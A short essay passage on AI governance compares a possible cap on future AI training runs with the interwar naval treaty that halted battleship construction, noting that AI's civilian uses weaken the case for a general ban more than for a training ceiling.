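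Finally, AI has civilian uses, while battleships had almost none. Few people outside the shipyards and the navy would have missed the Maryland's unfinished sisters. Gibbons quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a widely useful technology. This difference is a strong objection to a general ban on AI, which few people propose, but a weaker one to a ceiling on future training, which could leave existing models in use much as Hughes's plan left many battleships afloat. Campaigners would find it easier to ask voters to wait for a new model than to give up one they use every day.
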